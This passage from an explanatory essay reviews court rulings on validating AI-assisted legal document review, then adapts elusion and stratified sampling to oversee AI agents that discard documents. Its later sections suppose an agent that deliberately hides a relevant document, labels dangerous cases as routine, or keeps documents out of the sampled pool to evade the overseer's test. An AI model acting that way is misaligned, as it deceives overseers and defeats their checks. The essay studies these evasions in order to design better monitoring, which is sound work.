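Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' requests in an order filed on July 1. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the judge's description of aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". The parties' agreement required them only to disclose their use of such technology, which LinkedIn had done. The judge also held that a party seeking information about its opponent's search must identify "a specific deficiency" in what the opponent produced. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, and had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. The judge told the parties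 to discuss the searches and let the plaintiffs return to court if the two sides couldn't agree.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls this the right result, because a language model simply replaces one prediction method with another in a familiar process. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the company holds the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore have to find evidence of a gap before they can get the elusion figure, which might itself reveal a gap. The order doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle whether AI should make the final decisions, because the plaintiffs never challenged that.

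Parties can still agree to share more. A week later, another judge in the same district entered an agreed set of rules in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the rules require sampling of the discarded set at 95% confidence and cap elusion at 3%. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) adds that the parties agreed to let the requesting side sample documents excluded before the AI review. The cap is loose for a large collection, since it would allow 120,000 missed documents in a discarded set of 4,000,000.

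### The denial of three-strata validation

The second ruling came on August 19 in a federal case in Washington, D.C., about the companies that administer class action settlements. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that the judge had sided with the plaintiffs a month earlier on several disputes, including validation methods. The plaintiffs now wanted the defendants to sample documents marked non-responsive, documents marked responsive, and documents that never entered the review. These three groups differ from those in the 5,000,000-document example. Berman's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* quotes the court's reasoning at length.

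Both sides accepted the first sample. The defendants called the second superfluous, and the court agreed, because checking documents already marked responsive can't reveal missing ones. It can only show that the defendants handed over too much, which the rules don't prohibit.

The court's reasoning is correct about missing documents, but false positives also inflate recall estimates. In the 5,000,000-document example, leaving out this sample would raise the estimate only from 37% to 40%. The ruling would do much more harm if a company could also leave out the documents its reviewers had rejected, but those fall within the sample that both sides accepted.

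The court acknowledged that the third sample could have revealed missing documents. The plaintiffs argued that testing the search terms before the review and testing the whole process afterwards measure different things. The court replied that the review does not include the excluded documents, so a second test would duplicate the one the parties had agreed to run at the start. It noted that other courts are split on this.

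That reply depends on the standard of relevance staying the same, but people's understanding of a case can change even when the documents don't. In the supplier check, an email about fraudsters impersonating suppliers might look like general security advice until an invoice arrives with new bank details. Reviewers who judged a sample before then could wrongly approve the filter that removed the email.

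### What a relevance judge needs

An overseer can apply the elusion test to an AI agent if someone has kept the discarded material. The test needs less data than CESS because the overseer sets the selection probabilities. Unlike Re:CAP's probing questions, it estimates how much remains unfound. A person could read all 188 unread documents for one supplier, but sampling becomes useful across many runs. If the agent checks 10,000 invoices and leaves 188 documents unread for each, 1,880,000 documents remain unread.

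Whoever judges the sample needs the full text, a written standard of relevance, the question the agent was trying to answer, and enough knowledge of payments to recognize a warning. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that judges not know how the system classified each document, because that knowledge can bias them. To hide the classifications, an overseer could mix kept and discarded documents in one pile. The judges could then look at the system's decisions in a second pass and log every judgment they change.

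Even a good judge will miss documents that matter only indirectly, like the old staff directory that could have led to the fraud warning, so finding them requires a counterfactual replay.

A language model could judge far more documents than people can, but small error rates matter when relevant documents are rare. Let *e* be the true elusion, *s* the share of relevant documents the model recognizes, and *f* the share of irrelevant ones it wrongly flags. The share it flags is

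e × s + (1 − e) × f

If *e* is 0.1%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 1%, the model flags 1.08% of the documents, almost eleven times the true rate. In a sample of 10,000, it would flag about 108 documents, of which 8 would be relevant. A person could read all 108 in a day or so. But the model would also reject the other 2 relevant documents, so people have to check some of its rejections to estimate *s*.

### Sampling more where a miss would cost more

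Simple random sampling spends most of its effort on documents that could hardly matter. *Stratified* sampling divides the discarded set into groups and samples each at its own rate. The estimated number of missed documents is

Σ N_h × (x_h / n_h)

where N_h is the size of group *h*, n_h is the number sampled from it and x_h is the number of relevant documents in that sample.

Suppose 20,000 of the 1,880,000 unread documents belong to invoices with new bank details, and 100 of those are fraud warnings. A simple random sample of 2,000 would include about 21 documents from this group and have about a 10% chance of containing any of the 100 warnings. If the overseer instead takes 1,000 documents from this group and 1,000 from the rest, the sample would contain five of the warnings on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%.

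For an agent, useful groups could include large payments, irreversible actions, text lost in compaction, and tool results that conflict with the final report. The overseer has to define these groups without relying on the agent's assessment of risk, since the agent might label a dangerous case as routine. Low-risk groups still need some sampling. In this example, even if a sample of 1,000 from the other 1,860,000 documents contained no misses, there could still be about 5,600 misses among them.

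### Common errors and single omissions

If 2% of the documents a faulty search filter rejects should have been kept, a random sample of 2,399 rejected documents will contain about 48 of these mistakes. That is enough to detect the fault and to look for a pattern, such as a failure to match documents that use a supplier's old name.

A single deliberate omission is much harder to find. If an agent leaves out one document among *N* and the overseer samples *n*, the chance that the sample includes it is *n*/*N*. Reading 20 of the supplier's 188 unread documents gives an 11% chance of finding the fraud warning. Sampling 2,399 of all 1,880,000 gives a 0.13% chance of finding that email.

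Even a full count of the relevant documents among those discarded might not cause concern. One relevant document among 188 is an elusion rate of 0.5%, well below the 3% cap in the Cerebras case. If all 12 documents the agent opened were relevant, its recall would be 12 out of 13, or 92%. Both measures give the fraud warning the same weight as a duplicate purchase order.

An agent that hides documents repeatedly is easier to catch. If it hid one document in each of 20 cases like this, and the overseer read 20 discarded documents from each, the chance of finding at least one hidden document would be 89%. This assumes that the overseer would recognize a hidden document on reading it, and that the hidden documents are in the pool being sampled. An agent would avoid the test if it could keep a document out of that pool, the way LinkedIn's keyword searches removed documents before the AI could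 classify them.

A search for specific signs of a gap is more likely to find a single omission. Forrest suggests that lawyers use AI to look for attachments and reports that other documents mention but the other side never produced, for unexplained gaps in dates, and for documents that should match public records. In the supplier check, an overseer could search the discarded set for mentions of fraud or changed bank details, and look up every contract clause the agent's record cites. These searches don't estimate how much is missing overall, and they find only the kinds of omission someone thought to look for.
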